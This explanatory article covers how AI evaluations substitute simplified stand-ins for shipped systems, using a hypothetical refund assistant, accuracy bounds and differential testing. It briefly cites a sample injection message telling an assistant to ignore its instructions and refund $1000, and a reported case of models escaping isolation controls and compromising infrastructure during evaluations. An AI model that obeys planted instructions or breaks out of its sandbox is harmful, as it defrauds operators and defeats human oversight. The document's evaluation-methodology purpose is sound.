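# Simplified Stand-ins for Shipped AI Systems in Capability Evaluations: What They Show and How to Check Them

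## What a stand-in decision rule is and why evaluators use one

An evaluator tests an AI system by giving it a set of inputs and scoring the outputs. Often the evaluator does not run the actual product, such as a customer-service assistant, a content filter or a coding agent, because part of it is secret, slow, expensive or dangerous to switch on. Instead, the evaluator writes a simpler stand-in for that part and runs that. The replaced part is usually the one that decides what to do, for instance whether to block a message, pay out money or hand a case to a person. Engineers have long tested software with stand-ins, mostly for good reasons. But readers usually take the score as a fact about the product, even though it was measured using the stand-in, so somebody has to check how far it applies to the product.

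### A refund assistant and a two-line version of it

A hypothetical online shop has an assistant that handles refund requests. A language model receives the customer's message and the order record and scores how well supported the claim is, from 0 to 1. The assistant then applies policy rules, which bar refunds on clearance items and allow 30 days to return unwanted items and 60 days to return faulty ones. An account limit caps automatic refunds at $100 per customer in any 90-day period. The assistant denies any refund the policy forbids. It pays if the policy allows the refund, the score is at least 0.8 and the customer stays within the limit. It sends all other requests to a member of staff.

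An evaluator wants to know how a shop treats its customers but cannot access any part of the AI system that handles its refunds. She instead tests a single rule that grants a refund if the order is under $50 and less than 30 days old, and denies it otherwise.

Suppose a customer writes that a $42 kettle, ordered 12 days ago, leaks. The evaluator's rule grants a refund because 42 is below 50 and 12 is below 30. In the shop's version, the model scores the claim at 0.9, and the policy allows a refund because the kettle is faulty and well within the 60-day limit. But the same customer got $70 back last month, so this refund would bring the total to $112, which is over the account limit, and the shop's version sends the request to a member of staff. The evaluator's rule has no input for the customer's history. Even if it did, it could not refer the case to staff, because it has no third outcome.

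The two versions disagree in the opposite direction about a $65 lamp that failed after 40 days. The shop gives a refund to a customer with no earlier refunds, while the evaluator's rule refuses on both price and age. Both versions would refund the same customer for the leaking kettle, so an evaluator who tried only requests like that would see perfect agreement.

The shop is imaginary, but its design is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent (software in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps) better than fixed rules, because they involve judgment and exceptions. In the guide's diagram, a refund request passes through a moderation filter, length limits, blocklists and pattern checks before any money is refunded. The sample attack in that diagram is a message telling the assistant to ignore its instructions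 and refund $1000. The evaluator's rule is immune to this attack only because it doesn't take the customer's message as an input.

### The terms

The *shipped system* is the product as its users get it: the model, prompts, rules, thresholds, tools, safeguards and serving software together. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, stresses the difference between this system and the model alone. In its example, a general-purpose model may hallucinate a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may hallucinate a refund policy. A system that can act may also process the wrong refund, or claim to have taken an action it never took.

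The *decision path* is the sequence of components in the shipped system that turns an input into an action or verdict. In the shop, it runs from the model through the policy rules and the account limit, and sometimes ends with a person. The *decision rule* is the step on that path that maps scores or model outputs to an action, which in the shop is pay, deny or refer. Decision paths often include a person. For example, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets developers pause a run before a sensitive action until someone approves or rejects it.

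A *stand-in* is a reimplementation, usually simpler, that an evaluation runs in place of all or part of the shipped system's decision path. A stand-in that is drastically and deliberately simplified, such as the $50 rule, can more plainly be called a "toy rule". A *deviation* is any known difference between what the evaluation ran and what the shipped system runs.

The vocabulary comes from software engineering. *Test Doubles*, a chapter by Trenk and Bly on testing practice at Google, defines a test double as an object or function that can "stand in for a real implementation in a test", and fidelity as how closely its behavior resembles that of the real implementation. In their example, a payment function would normally call a credit card service, but the test swaps in a fake service that always reports success. The payment function itself still runs, whereas in the refund case the $50 rule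 replaces the system the evaluator means to report on.

A stand-in's *fidelity* is how closely its decisions match those of the shipped system on the inputs that matter for the claim, so it can differ from one claim to another. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on simulated tests for self-driving systems, concludes that the importance of the gap between simulator and road depends on how people use the results. Likewise, replacing a shipped system with a stand-in can invalidate some claims but not others.

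### Two things called a harness

In products where a model takes actions, the software around the model is called an *agent harness*, or scaffold. It gives the model tools and context, carries out its actions and controls when it retries or stops. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) exclude the model's weights and the environment the agent works on from the harness. They divide the harness into eight components, including memory, tool interfaces, sandboxing (limits on what the agent's code can reach) and a permission model, which determines which actions go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden.

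The refund assistant's account limit and referral to staff are permissions, so they belong to the harness. An evaluator could run the shop's exact model in other software and change the decision path without altering the model.

The *production harness* is the harness that the shipped product uses, including its system prompt and safeguards. An *evaluation harness* is separate software, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the infrastructure that hands out the tasks, runs them, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. For the shop, an evaluation harness might send in the kettle complaint twenty times and check the payment database after each attempt, but it has no part in deciding whether the customer gets her money. Its inputs are curated and static, as *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) points out, whereas a production harness takes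 whatever users send.

The two are easy to confuse because benchmarks often come with a standard agent harness, and an evaluator who plugs in a bare model ends up testing it in that harness. The choice of harness can change the score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where one model reaches 45.9% in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic offers as a product. Anthropic advises that the agent in an evaluation should work roughly as the one in production does. Some evaluators achieve this by testing the shipped software instead of a stand-in. For example, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares whole, unmodified production harnesses on coding tasks.

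### Five kinds of substitution

Evaluators can depart from a shipped system in five ways.

| Substitution | One-line example from the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| A component left out | The evaluator skips the account limit. |
| A rule simplified | A flat 30-day window replaces the separate windows for unwanted and faulty goods. |
| A threshold changed | Claims pass at a model score of 0.7 instead of 0.8. |
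| Hidden state dropped | Every request arrives as if from a customer with no earlier refunds. |
| A different serving pipeline | The shop's model and rules run behind the evaluator's own prompt and software. |

A toy rule usually combines several of these. The $50 rule leaves out the model, the account limit and the staff, simplifies the return policy, and keeps no record of customers between requests.

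Unplanned deviations also occur. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own filter for stopping prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input). CASCADE allows, blocks or refers each request. Their first preprint had reported the results of the rule engine alone as those of the complete system, but the full pipeline turned out to use a different rule module from the engine they had tested. The released code also held four candidate values for a single threshold, and because of a warm-up period, the filter blocked some texts early in the run and referred the same texts later. These deviations occurred even though Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had written the system and could inspect every line of it, so an outsider rebuilding someone else's product should expect to do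 worse.

Hidden state is probably the hardest of these differences to notice, because two systems can produce the same visible outputs while their hidden states differ. It includes whatever a system carries over from earlier activity, such as memory, counters, a warm-up phase, or the order in which requests came in. If one customer makes two valid $60 claims in a week, the shop pays the first to arrive and refers the other, so shuffling the test set can change the verdicts.

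Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reconstructed a recorded agent run under two settings in AppWorld, a benchmark built from simulated apps. Both reconstructions matched the record on printed output, database changes and test verdict. When sent the same password-reset call, both returned the same response but wrote different rows to the database, because their random-number generators were in different states. Giving both generators the same seed removed the difference in each of two repetitions. This is one case, and both reset codes could be valid, so it is not evidence of harm, but it shows that all three checks can match while leaving part of the state unexamined.

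### Why evaluators substitute

The most obvious reason to use a stand-in is lack of access. According to Singapore AISI, most evaluators reach a system through an API, a programming interface that takes inputs and returns outputs, and some deployments in sensitive or regulated sectors need custom connectors or work on the operator's premises. An API is enough to test the product as a black box, but it returns only the decision, not the rule behind it. Evaluators who want to examine how the rule works have to rebuild it first.

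Evaluators also use stand-ins to save time and money. At the throughput Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report, CASCADE's rule engine alone would process their 5,000 test inputs in about five seconds on a laptop, while the full pipeline, in which a local language model reviews the doubtful cases, would need about 70 minutes. If the system refers some cases to a person, an automated test must also employ someone to rule on them or invent that person's answers. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that running the real system in the real world is slow and covers only the situations that come up during the observed deployment. The paper suggests a ladder of evaluators, from an analytical model through simulators to the real system, in which the early evaluators need fewer resources and weed out bad candidates. A stand-in is well suited to an early stage, but presenting its score as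 the real system's is misleading.

Evaluators also want repeatable results. A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input, but a language model may not. In CASCADE, the reviewing model's verdicts on individual inputs varied between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove deliberate randomness. Trenk and Bly give tests that pass and fail at random as a reason to use a test double, because developers who stop trusting a test start ignoring it.

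Isolating one component of a system generally requires a substitution. To learn what the refund model contributes, an evaluator holds everything around it constant, which may mean replacing the shop's changing policy with a fixed one. Zhang and colleagues endorse a similar approach for comparing models, in which every model runs in the same specified harness. They also note that the resulting ranking holds only under that harness.

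The last reason to use a stand-in is to avoid harm during testing. An untested assistant with access to a live account could pay out real money, and Singapore AISI tells evaluators to sandbox their tests so that they do not affect live or connected services. But a stand-in can be more dangerous than the shipped system if it omits a safeguard. Gertler and colleagues recount OpenAI's report that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past isolation controls and compromised some of the company's research infrastructure and third-party systems. Those evaluations ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's deployed products.

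Trenk and Bly describe how Google engineers spent years freely replacing dependencies in tests because the tools made it easy. The replacements drifted out of step with the code they imitated, and the tests needed constant upkeep and rarely found bugs. The engineers now prefer the real implementation wherever it is fast, is deterministic and has simple dependencies, but few AI products meet all three conditions.

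### The system and its surroundings

An evaluator can run the shop's complete assistant while simulating everything around it. A second language model can play the customer, as in τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline support that Anthropic describes. A dummy payment tool can report a refund without moving any money. Simulating the surroundings in this way is a *mock*. It leaves the assistant's decision path unchanged, whereas a stand-in replaces part of that path, and the two need different checks.

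A mock matters here when it changes what the system decides. Suppose the shop's assistant runs with all its real code, but against a simulated order database that lists every parcel as delivered. Any customer whose parcel never came then appears to be lying, and the model wrongly marks the claim down.

Similar faults occur in published benchmarks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of clinical tasks, reports writing to a record when it has written nothing, and that the grader accepts this report as evidence. An agent that trusts the report moves on, but a more careful agent that checked the record would find no entry and might write it again. Simulated tools can mislead an agent in the same way during replay, where a test feeds recorded inputs to a system.

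## What a score earned by a stand-in can support

Suppose the evaluator runs the $50 rule on 1,000 past refund requests. Experienced staff have already agreed on the right answer to each one, and the rule matches them on 900. The 90% score describes the rule, but whether it also describes anything about the shop depends on what else the evaluator knows. Some claims require much more additional knowledge than others. The table lists five claims, starting with the easiest to support.

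| Claim | What it needs beyond the score |
|---|---|
| The stand-in performs this well. | Sound grading, enough inputs and a description of the stand-in |
| A behaviour or mechanism is possible. | An argument that the case carries over to the kind of system in question |
| The model behaves this way in a stated harness. | Evidence that the model, and not the harness, made the decisions that the score reflects |
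| One shipped system beats another. | A limit on how far each stand-in departs from its original, small enough compared with the gap |
| The shipped system succeeds or fails this often. | A limit on that departure for inputs that match real use |

Even as a claim about the stand-in itself, the 90% is uncertain. With 1,000 randomly sampled requests, it has a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Many evaluators leave such margins out. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

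One clear case can be enough to show that something is possible. For example, the $50 rule shows that a refund rule can ignore who the customer is and still refuse people from one town more often than people from another. If people in one town mostly buy kettles and people in another mostly buy washing machines, the rule refuses the washing-machine buyers far more often. The evaluator can show this without access to the shop, but she hasn't shown that the shop's assistant does it.

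A claim about a model in a stated harness can fail even when the evaluator describes the harness perfectly. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench. In this benchmark, an agent must collect every page of records from a simulated trade-data service that injects faults, remove duplicates and submit the clean set. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, fetched each page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, so the models only had to fill slots in a template.

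Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model's capability only if the harness leaves to the model every decision that the claim is about. If the harness makes some of those decisions, the evaluator can either return them to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system. The grading must also be sound. ComtradeBench's original scorer gave invented records 0.987, the same score it gave the correct ones, because it checked the format and the agent's own account of its work. When the researchers returned the decisions to the models and graded the records against the true ones, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored from 0.000 to 0.974.

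The same problem could arise with the refund assistant. If an evaluator applies her own 30-day window before requests reach the shop's model, and the window settles most of them, the score is a poor measure of how well the model judges evidence.

### How far apart two accuracies can be

To make claims about the shipped system from a stand-in's score, an evaluator needs some measure of how much the two differ. The simplest is the *disagreement rate*, d, the share of inputs on which they decide differently. An evaluator with access to both can estimate d by running them on the same inputs.

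Take a system that only says yes or no. Where the stand-in and the shipped system agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs contribute equally to both accuracies. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of all inputs on which only the stand-in is right, and b the share on which only the shipped system is right. Then:

d = a + b

accuracy of stand-in − accuracy of shipped system = a − b

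Neither a nor b can be negative, so a − b lies between −d and d, which means the two accuracies differ by at most the disagreement rate.

If the stand-in scores 90% on a test and disagrees with the shipped system on 4% of the inputs, the shipped system's accuracy on that test lies between 86% and 94%. It reaches either end only if the same system is right in every disagreement. If each system is right in the same number of disagreements, their accuracies are equal.

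The bound still holds when there is a third possible outcome, such as the shop's referral to staff. Both systems may then be wrong on an input where they disagree, so a + b can be smaller than d, which can only lower the largest possible gap between their accuracies. The same reasoning applies to other rates measured over all the inputs, such as the share of requests that end in a payment.

Two systems that rarely disagree overall can still disagree often within a group. Suppose they disagree on 2% of all requests, and 4% of all requests are fraudulent. If every disagreement falls on a fraudulent request, the systems treat half of the fraud differently. An evaluator who wants to report how well the shop catches fraud therefore needs the disagreement rate among fraudulent requests rather than the overall rate.

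How often a stand-in disagrees with the shipped system also depends on the mix of inputs. A stand-in that ignores repeat claimants' history might disagree with the shop's system on 1% of requests from first-time claimants and 30% of requests from repeat claimants. On a test set with 5% repeat claimants, the overall disagreement would be about 2.5%. If repeat claimants make up 20% of the shop's real traffic, it would be 6.8% there. A claim about how often the shipped system fails is therefore the hardest of the five to support, because the evaluator needs to know about both the system and its users.

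### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Two rules can have similar accuracy and still disagree often, although a small disagreement rate does guarantee similar accuracy. Two yes/no rules that are each wrong on 100 of the 1,000 refund requests are both 90% accurate. If they fail on the same 100 requests, they never disagree. If they share no errors, they disagree on 200 requests. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 errors and disagree on about 180 requests. In general, the number of disagreements is the sum of the two error counts minus twice the number of shared errors.

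So if the shop reports 90% accuracy and the evaluator's stand-in also scores 90% on the same requests, she has learned only that the stand-in and the shop's system disagree on at most 20% of them.

Machine-learning researchers use the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where several models predict about equally well but decide individual cases differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 data points and four simple classifiers. Each classifier gets 75 points right, the best any classifier of that kind can do, and no two get the same point wrong. Any two therefore disagree on 50 points, and no point gets the same answer from all four.

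Marx and colleagues also prove that if the best model has error rate e, and a competing model's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most 2e + ε of the cases. The refund example is the special case in which e is 10% and ε is zero. More accurate systems leave less room for disagreement, so matching the accuracy of a product that is 99% accurate is much stronger evidence about individual decisions than matching that of one that is 70% accurate.

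On real data, models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about many cases. Using records from COMPAS, a tool that courts have used to predict reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made different predictions for over 17% of the people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was used. The 17% figure is a worst case for that kind of model, because they searched for the competitor that disagreed most with the best one. A stand-in written to imitate a product would probably agree with it more often, but the evaluator can't establish that by comparing their accuracies.

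Two classifiers can make the same yes/no decisions and still estimate risk differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one puts the risk for a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Moving the cut-off to 20% would make their decisions on that case differ. An evaluator whose stand-in had matched every decision would therefore have to check it again if the shop changed its payment threshold.

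How closely a stand-in must match the shipped system depends on the claim. A shop can estimate roughly how many refunds it will pay next month using any stand-in with the right overall refund rate. But to find out why the shop refused a particular customer, or whether it would have refused someone else, she needs a stand-in that matches the system's individual decisions.

### When a ranking carries over

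Evaluators often want to know which of two products is better, and hope that stand-ins will rank the two correctly even if the scores are somewhat off. The disagreement bound gives a condition that guarantees the ranking is correct.

Let g be the measured gap in accuracy between the stand-ins for two products, A and B, with A ahead. The real A may be worse than its stand-in by up to its disagreement rate, d_A, and the real B may be better than its stand-in by up to d_B. The real lead of A is therefore at least:

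g − (d_A + d_B)

The measured gap fixes the order of the real systems only if it is larger than the two disagreement rates added together.

The gap between two stand-ins' scores guarantees the order of the originals only if it is larger than the two disagreement rates added together. Suppose the stand-ins for systems A and B score 84% and 80%, and each disagrees with its original on 3% of the inputs. The real A could then score 81% and the real B 83%, which would reverse the order. If each disagreed on 1%, A would keep a lead of at least 2 points. These figures all refer to one set of inputs, so conclusions about other inputs must also allow for sampling error.

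The ranking may still be correct when the gap fails the condition. If both stand-ins leave out the same component, and the omission lowers each score by 3 points, the errors cancel and the real gap is still 4 points. A ranking can therefore be more reliable than the scores it is based on, because it depends on the difference between the two errors, while an estimate of one system's accuracy includes the whole error in its stand-in's score.

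*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) reports a case of this among intrusion detectors that look for attacks in records of how a computer's processes, files and network connections interact. Some of the released code used the test answers to choose which saved version of a detector to report, which no operator could do before an attack. When Moon and colleagues removed this advantage from four configurations, with 40 trained models each, scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the detectors stayed the same, so someone relying on the inflated scores would have picked the right detector but expected far too much of it.

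An evaluator who assumes without checking that two stand-ins' errors cancel is relying on luck. Products can depend to very different degrees on a component the stand-ins lack, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that switching among τ-bench's four agent harnesses changed the order of the models. The evaluator needs some evidence about the direction of the errors, which disagreement rates alone don't provide.

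### Runs of many steps

An agent that takes many actions gives small disagreements many chances to occur. If a stand-in and the shipped system disagree with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they diverge at least once in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a stand-in and the shipped system disagree at 1% of steps, about 10% of 10-step runs diverge, and about 63% of 100-step runs do. Keeping divergence to about 10% over 100 steps would require disagreement of only 0.1% per step. So 99% agreement per step is quite poor for a long task, though it would be excellent for a system that makes one decision and stops.

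Assuming that disagreements are independent is convenient but often wrong. They may cluster in runs that involve an unusual tool or a difficult customer. Suppose each run has 100 steps and the stand-in disagrees with the shipped system at 1% of steps on average. If it disagrees at every step of 1% of the runs and never in the others, only 1% of the runs diverge. If it disagrees exactly once in each run, every run diverges. The evaluator therefore has to know how the disagreements are spread across runs, as well as the per-step average.

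The calculation also stops at the first divergence. After that, the two agents have different histories and may be looking at different data, so a disagreement rate measured on shared inputs no longer applies. One early difference can lead to others, or the agents can converge again.

Two runs can diverge and still reach the same outcome. The shop's assistant might read the order record before the return policy, while the stand-in reads the policy first. Their runs would then always diverge at the first step, but might still always end in the same refund decision. Runs can also diverge because an agent makes a mistake, which it may then notice and correct. If 63% of runs diverge and one in ten of those ends differently, the two systems disagree on about 6% of outcomes. When the score depends on final outcomes, the bound should use that 6%.

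A matching final answer is not enough to support claims about what happens along the way, such as how often an assistant opens records it has no reason to open or how much each task costs. Nearly identical steps don't guarantee the same outcome either, since two runs can match for 99 steps and differ only at the one that sends the money.

### Which way the error runs

The disagreement bound limits the size of the error but not its direction. The direction often matters more, for instance when a regulator wants to know whether a reported failure rate is likely to be too high or too low. What the evaluator left out of the stand-in gives a clue to the direction.

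Leaving out tools, context or supporting software tends to understate what a product can do, sometimes by a lot. In the ComtradeBench audit, the open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B tied with much stronger models when the production harness did most of the work, but both scored 0.000 when they had to do all of it themselves. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues point out that, for the weakest models, such a score reflects both bad decisions when the service malfunctions and failure at the mechanical task of writing out the whole cleaned set of records. A product could leave that task to ordinary code, so a zero earned without the harness is a poor prediction of how a product built on the same model would do.

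A shipped product can sometimes perform worse than its stand-in. Extra context can make a model perform worse, so the product's long prompt may work less well than the evaluator's short one. The product may also have time limits or restricted permissions that the evaluator didn't reproduce.

Leaving out safeguards tends to make the product look more harmful than it is, and in some cases it cannot make the product look less harmful. For example, the shop's account limit can only turn a payment into a referral. If the evaluator leaves out the limit and changes nothing else, then on any single request her version pays whenever the shop's does, and sometimes when the shop's doesn't. Her count of wrongful payments must therefore be at least as high as the shop's.

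That guarantee holds only if the safeguard does nothing but block and the run ends when it blocks. An agent that continues after a block may look for another way to finish its task, and that way may be worse. The product may also contain sources of harm that the stand-in lacks. For instance, the $50 rule is immune to trick messages, but that isn't evidence about the shop. If an evaluator omits both a safeguard and a vulnerable component, the two errors bias the score in opposite directions, and she can't tell from the score which is larger.

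These asymmetries explain why a stand-in's failure is weak evidence that the product can't do a task. A success shows that at least one arrangement of the model and its software works, and the product very probably has the ability too if it has everything the stand-in used. A failure rules out only the arrangement tested, and the cause may be a missing tool, too few attempts or a strict answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a specific structured format. Following such a format can be difficult in itself, and they recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries.

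In a hypothetical example, an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the shop's assistant can or can't spot forged receipts. Her stand-in lacks the shop's tool for enlarging images, so it would fail 60% of the time if the full assistant could do the task and 95% of the time if it couldn't. A failure would therefore raise the probability that the assistant can't do the task from 50% to about 61%. If adding the tool cut the 60% failure rate to 10% and left the 95% rate unchanged, a failure would raise the probability to about 90%, because the missing tool could no longer explain it.

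### The case for toy rules

Scientists often choose drastically simple models when they could build more realistic ones, and some of their reasons also apply to toy rules. So an evaluator may have good reason to choose a stand-in, which so far has looked like a poor copy she accepts when she can't have the original.

One reason is that anyone can work out by hand what the $50 rule will do with any order, and so can check whether the evaluation graded it correctly. Another is that the evaluator can change one thing at a time. If the evaluator extends the window from 30 days to 60 and refusals fall, the longer window caused the fall, because nothing else changed. In the shipped assistant, the same edit might also alter the prompt, and with it how the model interprets every claim, so a fall in refusals could have several explanations.

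*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) argues that toy models can give scientists real understanding despite being false in many details. Its central example is a model of housing segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Agents from two groups start at random positions on a grid, and each agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. After a few rounds the groups form separate clusters, although every agent would have been content in a mixed area. The model leaves out incomes, schools and landlords, but it still refutes the idea that segregation must come from strongly racist attitudes.

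Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-possibly" understanding. The model supplies a mechanism that could produce segregation, but doesn't show that this mechanism produced it in Chicago. A model of the Earth and the Sun that ignores the other planets can provide the stronger "how-actually" understanding, because astronomers can use Newtonian mechanics, which is well confirmed, to add the missing planets and correct the orbit. Schelling's model isn't based on a well-confirmed theory that researchers could use to correct for what it leaves out.

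Stand-ins for AI products can resemble either model. An evaluator who has the shop's source code knows what she left out, so she can restore the account limit, then the separate return windows, and see what each one changes. An evaluator who invented the $50 rule without seeing the code has no way to know what is missing. Her rule is closer to Schelling's grid and, like the grid, can show only how an outcome might arise.

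Making the rule more realistic also makes it harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues compare Schelling's grid with a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm that had 87,924 agents and drew on real demographic data. The Stockholm model was far more lifelike, but too complicated for a researcher to grasp in the same way. An evaluator who keeps adding the shop's rules to her toy rule may stop understanding it clearly long before she has a faithful copy.

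Even the modest claim that something is possible needs support from outside the model. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling objects to the common view that a credible toy model shows its result to be possible. Fiction can be coherent and convincing while describing something that can't happen, as in Philip K. Dick's story about police who rely on people who see the future to arrest murderers before the crime. She argues that anyone who wants to learn about possibility from a model has to specify which sense of "possible" they mean and what background knowledge keeps the modeller from going wrong.

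This objection applies to AI evaluations. The $50 rule shows that *some* refund software can treat two towns unequally without using any information about who the customers are. To say that a language-model assistant could do the same, the evaluator needs to know something about how such assistants use prices, and to say that this shop's assistant could, she needs to know that price affects its decisions. A toy demonstration that an agent could hide its mistakes is limited in the same way if the evaluator wrote the hiding into the rule herself.

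Machine learning researchers also build toy models, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, to imitate an opaque model so that the people affected by it can see roughly how it works. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, calls these "models of models" and argues that they are mainly meant to provide basic understanding, which doesn't require them to perform as well as the original. Users might learn from a small tree that a loan model depends heavily on income, but they shouldn't assume that the two have the same error rate.

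Evaluators have an advantage over Schelling because a stand-in represents another piece of software. If they have access to the shop's assistant, they can send it the same requests as the toy rule, whereas Schelling could not rerun the history of Chicago. The toy rule's clarity is no reason to skip that comparison when it is feasible.

Toy rules are especially useful for testing the evaluation itself. An article in The Transmitter makes a similar case for toy models in neuroscience: nobody knows how very large models work inside, so it is hard to tell whether a tool for analysing them gives meaningful results, whereas a toy model is simple enough to interpret. The script without a language model served this purpose in the ComtradeBench audit. It had no intelligence to measure, so its near-top score pointed to a fault in the benchmark, whether or not the script resembled any product.

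### The reply from construct validity

The main objection to toy rules is that their scores may measure the wrong thing, even when the rules are clear, controlled and perfectly repeatable. In measurement theory, this is a problem of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

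Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task meant to elicit it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. An evaluator can get all three right and still run the wrong system. If the phenomenon is how a shop treats its customers, real requests and careful grading don't help when the $50 rule makes the decisions.

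In their review, 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence for construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures concern benchmarks in general and don't show how often evaluators use stand-ins, but they suggest that many readers have little evidence for judging what a score means for real use. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the model's capabilities. A reader who takes a stand-in's score for the product's makes a further assumption of the same kind.

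A familiar name for the metric can make this leap easier. Moon and colleagues examined ThreaTrace, an intrusion detector with a reported precision of 0.938. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, so an operator would expect about 94 correct alarms in every 100. But the scoring method also gave credit for detections near an attack. Only seven of the 994 alarms the detector raised fell on items that its own answer key marked as part of an attack. The reported figure was reproducible, but it did not measure the share of correct alarms an operator would see.

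The objection is strongest against claims about how often a product succeeds or fails. It is much weaker against arguments like Schelling's, which aren't meant to measure Chicago. A defender of toy rules can accept the objection entirely and still use the rules to show that an outcome is possible, isolate a cause, or catch a faulty benchmark.

But a simple rule is suited to those uses only if it is as simple as described. Velox, a deliberately simple detector, was supposed to rely on fixed attributes of each file or process. Moon and colleagues found that a programming fault in how it reused memory also gave it information about how many connections each item had. When they fixed the fault and retrained a version meant to see only each item's type, its scores fell in every matched comparison on two computers. Researchers who had credited Velox's success to the fixed attributes were therefore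 mistaken about what information the detector they ran was using.

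## Comparing the stand-in with the real component, input by input

If the shop lets the evaluator run its refund assistant on a private copy of its database, she can send the same requests to the assistant and to her stand-in and measure the disagreement rate directly. Programmers call this *differential testing*. *Jas* (2026) credits the idea to a 1998 paper by McKeeman and names compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run, as its best-known success. Compilers for the same language should all give a program the same behaviour, so any difference is suspicious. A stand-in is deliberately simpler than the original, so the evaluator expects some disagreement and wants to know how much there is and which requests cause it.

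For this comparison, she has replaced the $50 rule with a more complete stand-in. It applies both return windows and can pay, deny or refer claims, but it scores them with a lightweight model of her own and keeps no record of earlier refunds.

### Fixing both versions

Before sending any requests, the evaluator records the shop's model, prompt, rules and thresholds, a snapshot of its database, and the code of her stand-in. If the shop edited its prompt halfway through, she would be comparing her stand-in with two different products.

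If the shop rents its model from a provider, the evaluator can't control how the provider runs it. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of consistency in financial agents, points out that identical settings don't guarantee identical computations. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a framework for re-running agents' decisions, records every field that a test left open or replaced as a possible cause of divergence. One field that is easy to miss is the current date. A customer may have complained about a faulty lamp on day 58, inside the 60-day limit. If the evaluator runs that request two weeks later against the current date, the assistant will deny it.

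Thresholds need particular care when the system calculates them from data. Some of the intrusion detectors that Moon and colleagues audited raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest score from a reference period without attacks. When the researchers gave one detector only a small sample of its reference day, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and the test scores did not change. Anyone rebuilding such a detector has to use the same reference data as well as the same code.

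### Choosing the inputs

Most of the inputs should be a random sample from real use, because the disagreement rate depends on which inputs are tested. Each request also needs the customer's earlier refunds loaded into the shop's database. Without them, every customer looks new, the account limit never applies, and the stand-in appears more faithful than it is.

A random sample contains few requests close to a threshold, where small differences between two rules show up. For example, a rule that pays when the score is above 0.8 and one that pays when it is at least 0.8 disagree only on claims that score exactly 0.8. The evaluator therefore adds requests aged 30, 31, 60 and 61 days, claims that score just below, exactly at and just above 0.8, and customers whose refund would bring their total to exactly $100.

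*CornerCase* (2026) automates this comparison for programs that implement the same protocol. A language model writes extreme inputs, and a script runs them on every implementation and logs each input on which any two respond differently. Tests that cover only expected cases can be misleading. In *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026), software that decides whether to admit a proposed action looked consistent on a narrow set of cases, but an adversarial inspection with more inputs found 15 conflicts with the reference version.

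The evaluator should report the threshold cases separately. If 300 random requests produce 12 disagreements, the estimated disagreement rate for the shop's traffic is 4%. If 100 threshold cases produce another 25, pooling the two sets gives 9.25%, which describes neither the shop's traffic nor anything else of interest. The disagreements from the threshold cases are mainly useful as a list of differences to explain.

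### Running both and logging every stage

The stand-in and the real component must receive the same input, character for character. For both, the evaluator logs each stage's output, the threshold in force and the score used for the decision. When the final decisions differ, the log shows where the two versions first diverged.

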